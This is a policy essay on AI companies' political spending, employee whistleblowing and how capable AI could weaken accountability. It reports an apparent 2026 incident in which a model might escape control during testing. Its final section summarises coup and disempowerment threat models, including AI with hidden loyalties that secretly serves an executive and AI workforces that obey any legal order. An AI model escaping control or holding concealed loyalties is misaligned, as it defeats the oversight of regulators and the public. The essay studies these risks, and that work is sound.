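| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

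In South Carolina, Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used the AI industry's support for Graham against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Did the money make a difference?

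These results don't show that money is useless, because most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 42% of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, and 22% as a vote for him. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) describes how wealthy donors with no particular interest in AI also backed losers. We can't tell from one election whether Graham would have lost by more without the AI industry's help, or whether she would have won without the nickname.

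High win rates would have been just as misleading. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Giving money to a candidate who would have won anyway raises the win rate without changing who sits in Congress, although it may earn the candidate's gratitude.

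Better evidence comes from experiments that compare voters a campaign contacted with similar voters it didn't. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 of these experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. So it made sense for the AI networks to concentrate on primaries, and the Bores race was a better test of their power than South Carolina.

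The biggest effect may be on politicians who never become targets. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A state legislator who reads that an industry spent $8 million against Bores might drop her own bill, and this wouldn't show up in any election result. But she would also read that Bores attracted even more money in his favour and that the opponent who beat him adopted similar policies, and she might reasonably conclude that regulating AI is fairly safe politically.

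### What voters want, and how much they care

Americans are worried about AI and broadly want the government to regulate it. A March poll by NBC News found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In a September CNN poll, more than three-quarters of respondents had fears or concerns about AI's growth, and seven in ten opposed building data centres in their communities (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, a poll by the advocacy group AIPI, 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 6% preferred no regulation. The wording probably inflated the 81%, since "guardrails" sounds harmless and could mean almost anything from a warning label to a licence.

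Americans tend to distrust AI companies, but they also doubt that the government will regulate AI effectively. In an August 2024 survey of 5,410 U.S. adults, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

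AI does much worse when pollsters ask people to rank it against other issues. In May, Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts to pick "the most important issue that Congress should make a top priority", and 1% chose AI. Blue Rose Research's survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg cites, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue. Likewise, only 6% of the senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues.

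These surveys predate the July incident, but AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes in November either. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all fifty states. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for everything else. AI could still have affected some votes through the economy, since people who blame data centres for their electricity bills may see that as an economic issue.

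A voter who cared only about AI would not have found it easy to choose a party either. In Pew Research Center's July survey of 3,554 adults, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy.

### Voting on AI directly

Ballot measures avoid the bundling problem because each covers one subject, and where citizens can propose them, a hostile legislature can't keep the subject off the ballot. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures on 3 November, Stan reports. In exit polls, big majorities also opposed building data centres in their own communities (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)).

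This was voters' clearest verdict on AI in 2026, and it affects the computing power that companies need to train and run larger models. But a developer that loses a vote in one county can try another county, state or country. The votes also concern where computers go, not what companies do with them. If a town refuses a data centre because of its noise and electricity use, that doesn't affect whether OpenAI runs hacking tests in the data centres it already has.

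Statewide proposals about AI itself have made less progress. In California, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure in 2025 to restrict chatbots for minors, and OpenAI responded with a milder one. The two organizations merged their measures in January 2026, and no statewide vote appears to have followed. The threat of a vote led OpenAI to negotiate, but the episode also showed that a company with money for signatures and advertising can use the same process to propose rules it prefers.

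### Will public concern force action?

Politicians may eventually act on a subject that voters rank low, and optimists can point to drug regulation as an example. In 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to make drug companies prove that their products worked was stuck in Congress. That July, newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. By October both chambers had unanimously passed a strengthened bill, though most voters had presumably not ranked drug regulation among their top issues that spring.

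Some of the same conditions exist for AI. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about tech accountability, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The group has an interest in making the issue look like it wins votes, but campaigns don't usually pay for messages that fail in their own testing. After a disaster, legislators could also start from the Senate's existing draft bill on unsafe models.

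Public support doesn't always change the law, though. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. The proposal got 54 votes in the Senate and needed 60. Many of the minority who opposed gun control would vote on that issue alone, while most supporters wouldn't. AI companies have no comparable bloc of voters, so in this respect they are weaker than the gun lobby.

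It is more doubtful that politicians would respond in the right way. Tech Oversight found that the most common messages linked technology companies to the cost of living and to corruption in Washington. A politician can satisfy voters angry about electricity prices by making data centres pay more for power. This may be good policy, but it wouldn't give any official the authority or the information to stop a dangerous experiment. Public concern will probably produce some AI legislation, but much of it may have little to do with how the companies train and test their models.

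### Why small groups often beat large ones

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard reason for pessimism. People who share an interest won't necessarily organise to defend it, because each benefits from success whether or not they contributed. Small groups with a lot at stake overcome this problem more easily.

Suppose a safety law would be worth $50 to each of 260 million American adults and would cost five AI companies $1 billion each. The public would gain $13 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the law is well worth passing. But a citizen who spends $100 campaigning for it loses money even if she succeeds, while a company that spends $100 million to defeat it comes out $900 million ahead. Companies, like citizens, would each prefer that others pay for the campaign, but five companies can monitor one another and agree to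 split the bill, which 260 million people can't do.

The rapid growth of AI fortunes seems to make this worse. The AI super PACs together spent $79 million on Congress in 2026, less than a day of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it announced in April. OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign finance, estimated that total spending on the 2024 federal elections was about $16 billion. At the April rate, Anthropic would take in that much in a little over six months.

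Yet the committees had plenty of money in 2026. Leading the Future had millions left over, and Meta asked for some of its money back. They lacked a way to turn money into votes once their support had become embarrassing. Olson's theory also applies less to voting than to most political activity. People who are already at the polling station can vote against an AI-funded candidate with no extra effort, if they have heard about the funding.

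The theory even helps explain the defeats over data centres. The people who live beside a proposed site are a small group with a lot at stake. They face noise and a possible fall in the value of their houses, and most of those affected can meet in a school hall. The risk that a model escapes its developer's control is spread over everyone on Earth, so almost nobody has a personal reason to attend a hearing about it.

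The AI industry's money is therefore likely to be most effective where few voters are watching, such as in negotiations over the definition of a reportable incident. SB 53's sponsors weakened the bill in negotiations of this kind. Richer companies can hire more lobbyists and fund more friendly research without putting an unpopular name on a campaign advertisement.

### Companies on both sides

Olson's theory works best for an industry whose members agree, and the AI industry is divided. People connected with OpenAI paid to defeat Bores, while people connected with Anthropic paid to elect him. This division makes supporting regulation less dangerous for politicians, since one network may defend them if the other attacks. It also means that "AI money won" or "AI money lost" is often a meaningless summary. In Florida's 25th District, for example, AI money backed opposing sides, so some of it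 was bound to win and some to lose.

But citizens who want regulation then rely partly on a company that the regulation would cover. White's tracker notes that critics suspect Anthropic of favouring policies that would help its own business. Safety rules with high fixed costs, for instance, burden a rich developer less than a small rival. Even if Anthropic sincerely supports such rules, it may not help pass a rule that would constrain it more than its competitors. Its leaders could also change their minds and withdraw its money.

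Voters could judge all this more easily if they knew who was paying. Anthropic is Public First Action's only publicly known donor, and its gift isn't supposed to fund election campaigning, so at least some of the money behind the network's campaigning is anonymous (Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*). On the other side, Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

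Lasher showed that a candidate can support AI regulation and win without owing anything to either network, but he had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, a billionaire from a different industry.

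## Can engineers and other employees hold their leaders to account?

Most voters learned of the July 2026 incident from the news after it was over, but some of OpenAI's engineers had seen unauthorised traffic in May. Employees are often the first to know about a dangerous decision, and leaders need at least some of them to train a model. But an engineer normally has no say in who runs the company and no right to block a release. Her influence depends on what happens if she leaves, complains or discloses what she knows.

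### Leaving, objecting and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can object and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty, their attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave. Some loyal members object more forcefully, while others keep quiet and hope things improve.

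Resignations hurt a company only if it struggles to replace the people who leave. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, so the best researchers are evidently scarce, at least until AI can do more of their work. Recruits have some influence too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that he asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has a motive to believe this, since it helps justify Anthropic's existence, but companies that compete so hard for staff probably notice why candidates turn them down.

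Employees' objections have more influence when leaders think the objectors might leave. However, the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and then they can't object from inside. Hirschman also noticed that leaving doesn't always get people away from the problem. A researcher who quits because she fears her employer's models is still exposed to any harm they cause. This is a good reason to stay and argue, but it can also be an excuse for someone who wanted to stay anyway.

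An employee can also take what she knows to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. California's lawyers complained of receiving a few dozen redacted messages from OpenAI. They could learn a great deal from one engineer who told them which messages to demand. Disclosure needs fewer people than a walkout, but it puts each of them at greater risk, so legal protection matters more.

### Google and Project Maven

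In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with image recognition, under a programme called Project Maven. The next spring, several thousand employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff it wouldn't renew the contract. Pichai then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

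This is still the clearest case of employees changing a decision by an AI company's leaders. It helped that the concession was cheap. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million to Google, whose parent company took in more than $100 billion a year. Executives had hoped, though, that it would lead to much bigger contracts.

The employees had won a policy that Google's leaders could reverse once the pressure eased. Other contractors continued the work on Maven. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

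### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement itself. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the company, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

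OpenAI backed down within days, promising not to cancel anyone's vested equity and releasing most former employees from the agreements. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to cancel equity, but Piper then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to do so.

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control much more capable AI, also resigned that month. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded his team. Less than two weeks after he left, it created the Safety and Security Committee, which later got the power to halt releases. The resignations may have hastened the committee's creation, but OpenAI connected it to the training of its next model.

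In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. They asked companies to drop agreements that suppress criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to tolerate public disclosure if those channels failed. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns that October, but no leading developer appears to have accepted all of the requests.

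The leaders therefore gave up a contract term they could no longer defend once people could read it, but they were much less willing to let employees decide when confidential information should become public.

### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to stop the company from leaving the nonprofit's control. OpenAI abandoned that plan the next month under pressure from the attorneys general. The former employees had no power to stop it, but they could inform people with that power about what the nonprofit's control had meant inside the company.

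Employees who object from inside a company may lose their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her opposing a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her colleagues probably can't tell who is right, so the firing may discourage them from objecting even if OpenAI's account is true.

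In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest employee statement so far. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the request, which was for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown. The statement did not confront company leaders, and Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. It therefore puts little pressure on them, although employees can later remind them that they signed.

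On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

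Coxon had a large audience but thin evidence. He had spent only four months of his three-year career in AI at Anthropic. In *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its rivals, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He was well placed to make this forecast, but because it was only a forecast, it gave investigators little to follow up.

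Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on testing whether models are safe, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He meant that Anthropic didn't yet know how to make an AI far more capable than people reliably do what people want. Joe Benton, a former manager of a safety team at Anthropic, also called for more transparency and independent safeguards (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence*).

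Anthropic doesn't appear to have punished Hubinger, which is to its credit. But its leaders already say in public that AI is extremely dangerous, so he wasn't contradicting them on the main point. Somebody who revealed that a particular safeguard had failed just before a launch would be a much harder test of the company's tolerance.

Four days after Coxon's announcement, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the biggest concession of the period. Amodei had promised outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic and called for slower progress. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step of granting access. By November, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators.

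Coxon may have affected the timing of this commitment more than the decision to make it, since four days is a short time to prepare one. The first reason Amodei gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was how fast AI had advanced since roughly the summer. The July incident and the employees' statement were presumably also on his mind.

The evaluators can report what they find, but they can't stop a training run. It is also unclear whether AI development has slowed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Amodei still thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

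### What whistleblower law protects

No American law protects every employee who reports a danger. California has long protected workers who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 adds some protection for reporting dangers, but only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify.

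| Rule | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
| New York's labour law, in force | Employees, former employees and many contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
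| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Employees and contractors, current or former | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced model | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with power to act |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The company or an authority; the public in limited cases |

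SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, to send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and to tell officers and directors about these reports every quarter. These requirements could matter more than the protection against retaliation, because directors who receive a written warning can't later say it never reached them. That would help shareholders who sue over a failure of oversight.

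The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would offer stronger remedies. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department hadn't decided within 180 days, take the employer to a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. An engineer on $400,000 a year who won after 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay, a large award that would still be a very small expense for the company.

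The bill has sponsors from both parties, but BillTrack50 lists no action on it since it was referred to a committee in May 2025. Its main sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

Under the European directive, an employee can go public if an authority fails to act on her report in time, or sooner if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. If she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that the harm was unconnected to the report. But most frontier researchers work in the United States, and a European rule may do little to help someone fired in San Francisco.

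Securities law gives employees another route. Since Anthropic listed its shares, federal law has protected its employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, and one award was $279 million. An engineer who reported a false safety claim in a prospectus could therefore receive a large award, but the AI bill offers no comparable reward.

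### When the danger is lawful

Most whistleblower laws protect employees only when they report that somebody has broken a rule. The signatories of the "right to warn" letter objected that many of the risks they feared came from conduct that wasn't yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues apply this objection to the July incident. They say it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee if she had warned the government beforehand that a model might escape during testing.

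SB 53 might not have helped either, because it sets such a high threshold for catastrophic risk. Before the tests, an engineer would have had to judge whether an escape could plausibly meet that threshold, and her job would have depended on the answer. She would have needed only reasonable cause for her belief, but a cautious lawyer would probably have advised her to say nothing until she had more evidence.

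The federal bill would fill much of this gap, because an employee could report that her employer had failed to deal with a serious danger even if it had broken no law. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the employee would have to act in good faith but wouldn't have to prove a violation. The standard of a "substantial and specific" danger comes from the law that already protects federal employees, so judges have experience with it.

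But the bill wouldn't protect someone who went to a journalist or posted on X, as Coxon did. This limit is defensible, because a public post about a model's hacking abilities might help criminals, and employees can misjudge what is safe to publish. However, officials may do nothing with a report. If an employee reports a danger that is lawful, California's attorney general may have no law to enforce. The European approach seems better, because it lets people go public once official channels have had a fair chance to act.

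### Why employees keep quiet

Equity is probably the strongest pressure. A stake worth $2 million when investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion would have been worth nearly $20 million at its 2026 valuation of $852 billion, ignoring dilution. Employees usually earn their shares over several years and forfeit the rest if they leave early. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, which probably made the sacrifice easier to afford.

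Listing a company on the stock market changes this pressure but doesn't remove it. Before a listing, employees often need the company's permission to sell their shares, which makes it risky to annoy the people in charge. Once the shares trade freely, employees can sell the ones they have earned and resign with enough money to live on. Anthropic's listing may therefore free its early employees to speak out while giving newer ones more to lose.

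Confidentiality agreements discourage disclosure, even though they can't lawfully prevent every report. Federal law lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. But this exception doesn't clearly cover a danger that breaks no law, and an engineer who wants to explain why a test is unsafe may have to describe methods her employer keeps secret.

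Many employees also believe in what they are building. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), summarising a *Washington Post* article, reports that Amodei leads Anthropic's staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Such talks can make dissent feel like disloyalty to the mission. They also give employees a standard to hold him to, since a chief executive who often explains why safety matters will find it awkward to be asked why he skipped a test.

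The fear that a less careful rival will gain is the hardest pressure to counter. Coxon acknowledged that researchers see the hazards and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. The fear may be justified, but people can use it to excuse almost any decision to continue, and an engineer at one company has no good way to check whether it is well founded.

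Employees at several companies could weaken this argument by acting together. If engineers at every leading American developer refused to run a certain kind of test, none of those companies would gain an advantage over the others, though Chinese developers still might gain one. The July statement showed that staff at rival companies can organise, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to work. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but usually not over what their employer makes, so their best protection would be to act in large numbers.

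### Who holds the engineers to account?

Engineers, like their leaders, are unelected. During the Maven dispute, critics asked why Google's programmers should decide which tools the armed forces could have, and the government later asked a similar question about Anthropic's leaders. Employees also do not always use their power to promote safety. The staff who helped restore Altman in November 2023 had a lucrative share sale at stake.

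An engineer answers to her manager, but the manager is more likely to reprimand her for missing a deadline than for not objecting to one. People injured by her carelessness could sue her, but they usually prefer to sue her employer, which has more money. In practice, hardly anyone outside the company can make her explain her work.

Doctors, lawyers and many civil engineers need a licence to practise. A body independent of their employer sets standards, hears complaints and can revoke the licence of anyone who falls far short of them. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. Prosecutors brought no charges, but two of the engineers responsible for the design lost their Missouri licences.

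A licence can also protect an engineer from her boss. If the law requires a licensed engineer to approve a building's plans, she can refuse to approve unsafe ones, and her employer can't have an unlicensed colleague approve them instead. A licensed replacement would have the same duty to refuse, and would also risk their career by approving them.

AI engineering has no professional body that can bar people from the work. Developers can hire anyone to train a frontier model, and most American states exempt engineers in private industry from licensing. The organisation that writes the licensing exams for American engineers introduced one for software in 2013, but it attracted only 81 candidates and ended in 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has a code of ethics that tells members to avoid harm. It can expel members who break the code, but engineers don't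 need to be members to work at OpenAI.

Licensing every AI engineer now would be premature. A disciplinary board can check a walkway against established rules about loads, but there are no comparable rules for a safe training run. A compulsory exam would also keep out capable people, and the methods they learned for it might be out of date within a year. Licensing only the few employees who approve hazardous tests or major releases would be more practical. A board could revoke someone's license for hiding a failed test or falsifying a record, and it wouldn't need to decide what makes a model safe.

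Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest another kind of protection, modelled on Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line without being punished. A similar rule for AI tests seems to carry little risk, since a needless stop would waste some computing time and perhaps delay a release. But it works only if the person who can stop the test recognises the danger. The rule would not have changed the minds of the OpenAI responders who saw no need in June to stop a suspicious evaluation, but a licensing board could at least have asked them to justify their advice.

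## How could more capable AI weaken these levers?

An engineer's objection can influence a company only while the company needs engineers. People who expect AI to weaken accountability apply the same reasoning to nearly everyone who can constrain a leader. They argue that leaders accept limits because they need other people to write their code, run their offices, staff their armies and pay their taxes, and those people can refuse. AI can do a growing share of that work, which makes leaders less dependent on people and less affected when they refuse.

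*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) applies this argument to the extreme case in which a small group seizes control of a state. It observes that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole economies and governments. It argues that these serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function.

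The argument is incomplete because leaders can also be coerced by people whose work they don't need. A judge can fine a company that doesn't depend on judges, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models without anyone refusing to work. A chief executive who replaced the staff with AI would still be subject to the law. Anyone who thinks accountability as a whole will fade also has to show that AI weakens the people who can coerce leaders, for instance because they can't see what a company has built or because punishing it would do them too much harm.

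### Would a walkout still work?

OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to quit, which worked because the company was worth little without them. Whether such a threat would work today depends on how much of their work AI could do on its own.

Anthropic has published the most evidence on this. *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

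Writing code is only part of building a model, and a broader measure gives a much lower figure. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, according to data the company released in September (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. A Chinese news report on the same data, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that the share had been below 1% in February and that Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Claude also graded the tasks, so the figures deserve some caution.

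A team from the evaluation nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to check whether this automation makes the company faster. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

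A walkout would still do Anthropic enormous damage, because people choose which problems to work on and decide which results to trust, and Anthropic says Claude remains well behind them at choosing goals. That advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, then asked various models what they would have done next. Its best model made a better choice than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the test can't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher, and the improvement over five months is more informative than either score.

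Employees could keep the power to stop research even after AI takes over most of their work. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, and AI takes over everything except the decisions that 50 of them make. If those 50 resigned, research would stop just as if all 1,000 had left, so each of them would have more power than before. But the chief executive would have to keep only 50 people happy, and could choose them for their loyalty and pay them extremely well. If AI later learned to make their decisions too, resignations would no longer stop the research.

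### The three risks in *AI-Enabled Coups*

Forethought's report is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. AI in April 2025 was far below that level. The report identifies three ways such AI would make a coup easier. All three could also weaken ordinary accountability, even if no one attempts a coup.

More capable AI could give a company's leaders a workforce loyal only to them. A chief executive has to persuade human employees, some of whom will refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, but could have AI workers trained simply to obey. Forethought thinks this could happen without any sinister plan. In one of its scenarios, some engineers at an AI company want their AI replacements to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. As a result, the AI will carry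 out any legal order, even an unethical one.

Such a workforce would end the leaders' dependence on staff and remove the human witnesses on whom investigators rely. But AI agents can leave a complete record of what they did, so an investigator who obtained the logs might learn more from them than from people's memories.

AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve its users or a government while secretly serving someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Overseers would then not even know whom the system works for. If a regulator used the company's models to check the company's work, the regulator would also lose its independence.

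No developer is publicly known to have done this. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very hard to do secretly to a prominent model, because it would take a lot of technical work that somebody would probably notice. The danger grows if AI does that work for a chief executive and if the auditors have weaker AI than the company they audit. Detection methods will improve too, and nobody knows whether concealment or detection will gain more.

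The remaining risk is that only a few people will have access to the most capable AI. If everyone had equally capable AI, different groups could keep each other in check. A large advantage would leave overseers no time to respond, because leaders could act before anyone else understood what they were doing. In the extreme case, courts would also lose their power over these leaders because nobody could enforce court orders against them.

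A milder version is easier to imagine and would not necessarily break the law. A company might use its best unreleased model to plan its lobbying and legal defence, while the regulator relied on models the company sold to the public. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that leading companies could turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation.

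### Models that stay inside the company

Developers already use their models internally for months before releasing them, according to Forethought. As progress speeds up, the same delay leaves outsiders further behind. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks models can reliably complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. If a company's newest internal model stays eight months ahead of its newest public one, the internal model could handle tasks a little over twice as long as the public one at the older rate, and four times as long at the current rate.

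Even invited evaluators can't tell the public everything they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, particularly for people who want AI development to slow down, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusions and little of the evidence for them.

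In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) gives an example of what the public version of a report can leave out. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version put the central estimate just below a doubling and added that the true figure might plausibly have been above it. The public statement wasn't false, but a reader of the private version would have been more worried. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

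This route removes information, and it has the best current evidence because the July 2026 incident also began with models that only OpenAI's staff could observe. But companies are also publishing more than they used to. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of the 26% figure, Anthropic concedes that outsiders can't see what happens inside AI companies and promises that outside evaluators will monitor such figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. He was responding to OpenAI, which had published its own record a month earlier, and acknowledged that companies rarely share such data.

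These disclosures are useful but voluntary. The companies chose what to measure and when to publish it, and they could stop publishing if the numbers became embarrassing.

### Governments that need their suppliers

Governments could also lose the ability to punish a company because they rely on its products. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes how officials may still sign the decisions while the AI infrastructure they use determines which decisions are feasible. AI makes the government more capable but also more dependent on whoever provides it.

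These levers depend on officials being independent of AI companies, and more capable AI could weaken that independence. If an agency runs its tax audits and cyber defences on one company's models, its officials have reason to fear a dispute with that company, because it might disrupt this work. The company wouldn't have to threaten them for this to be a concern.

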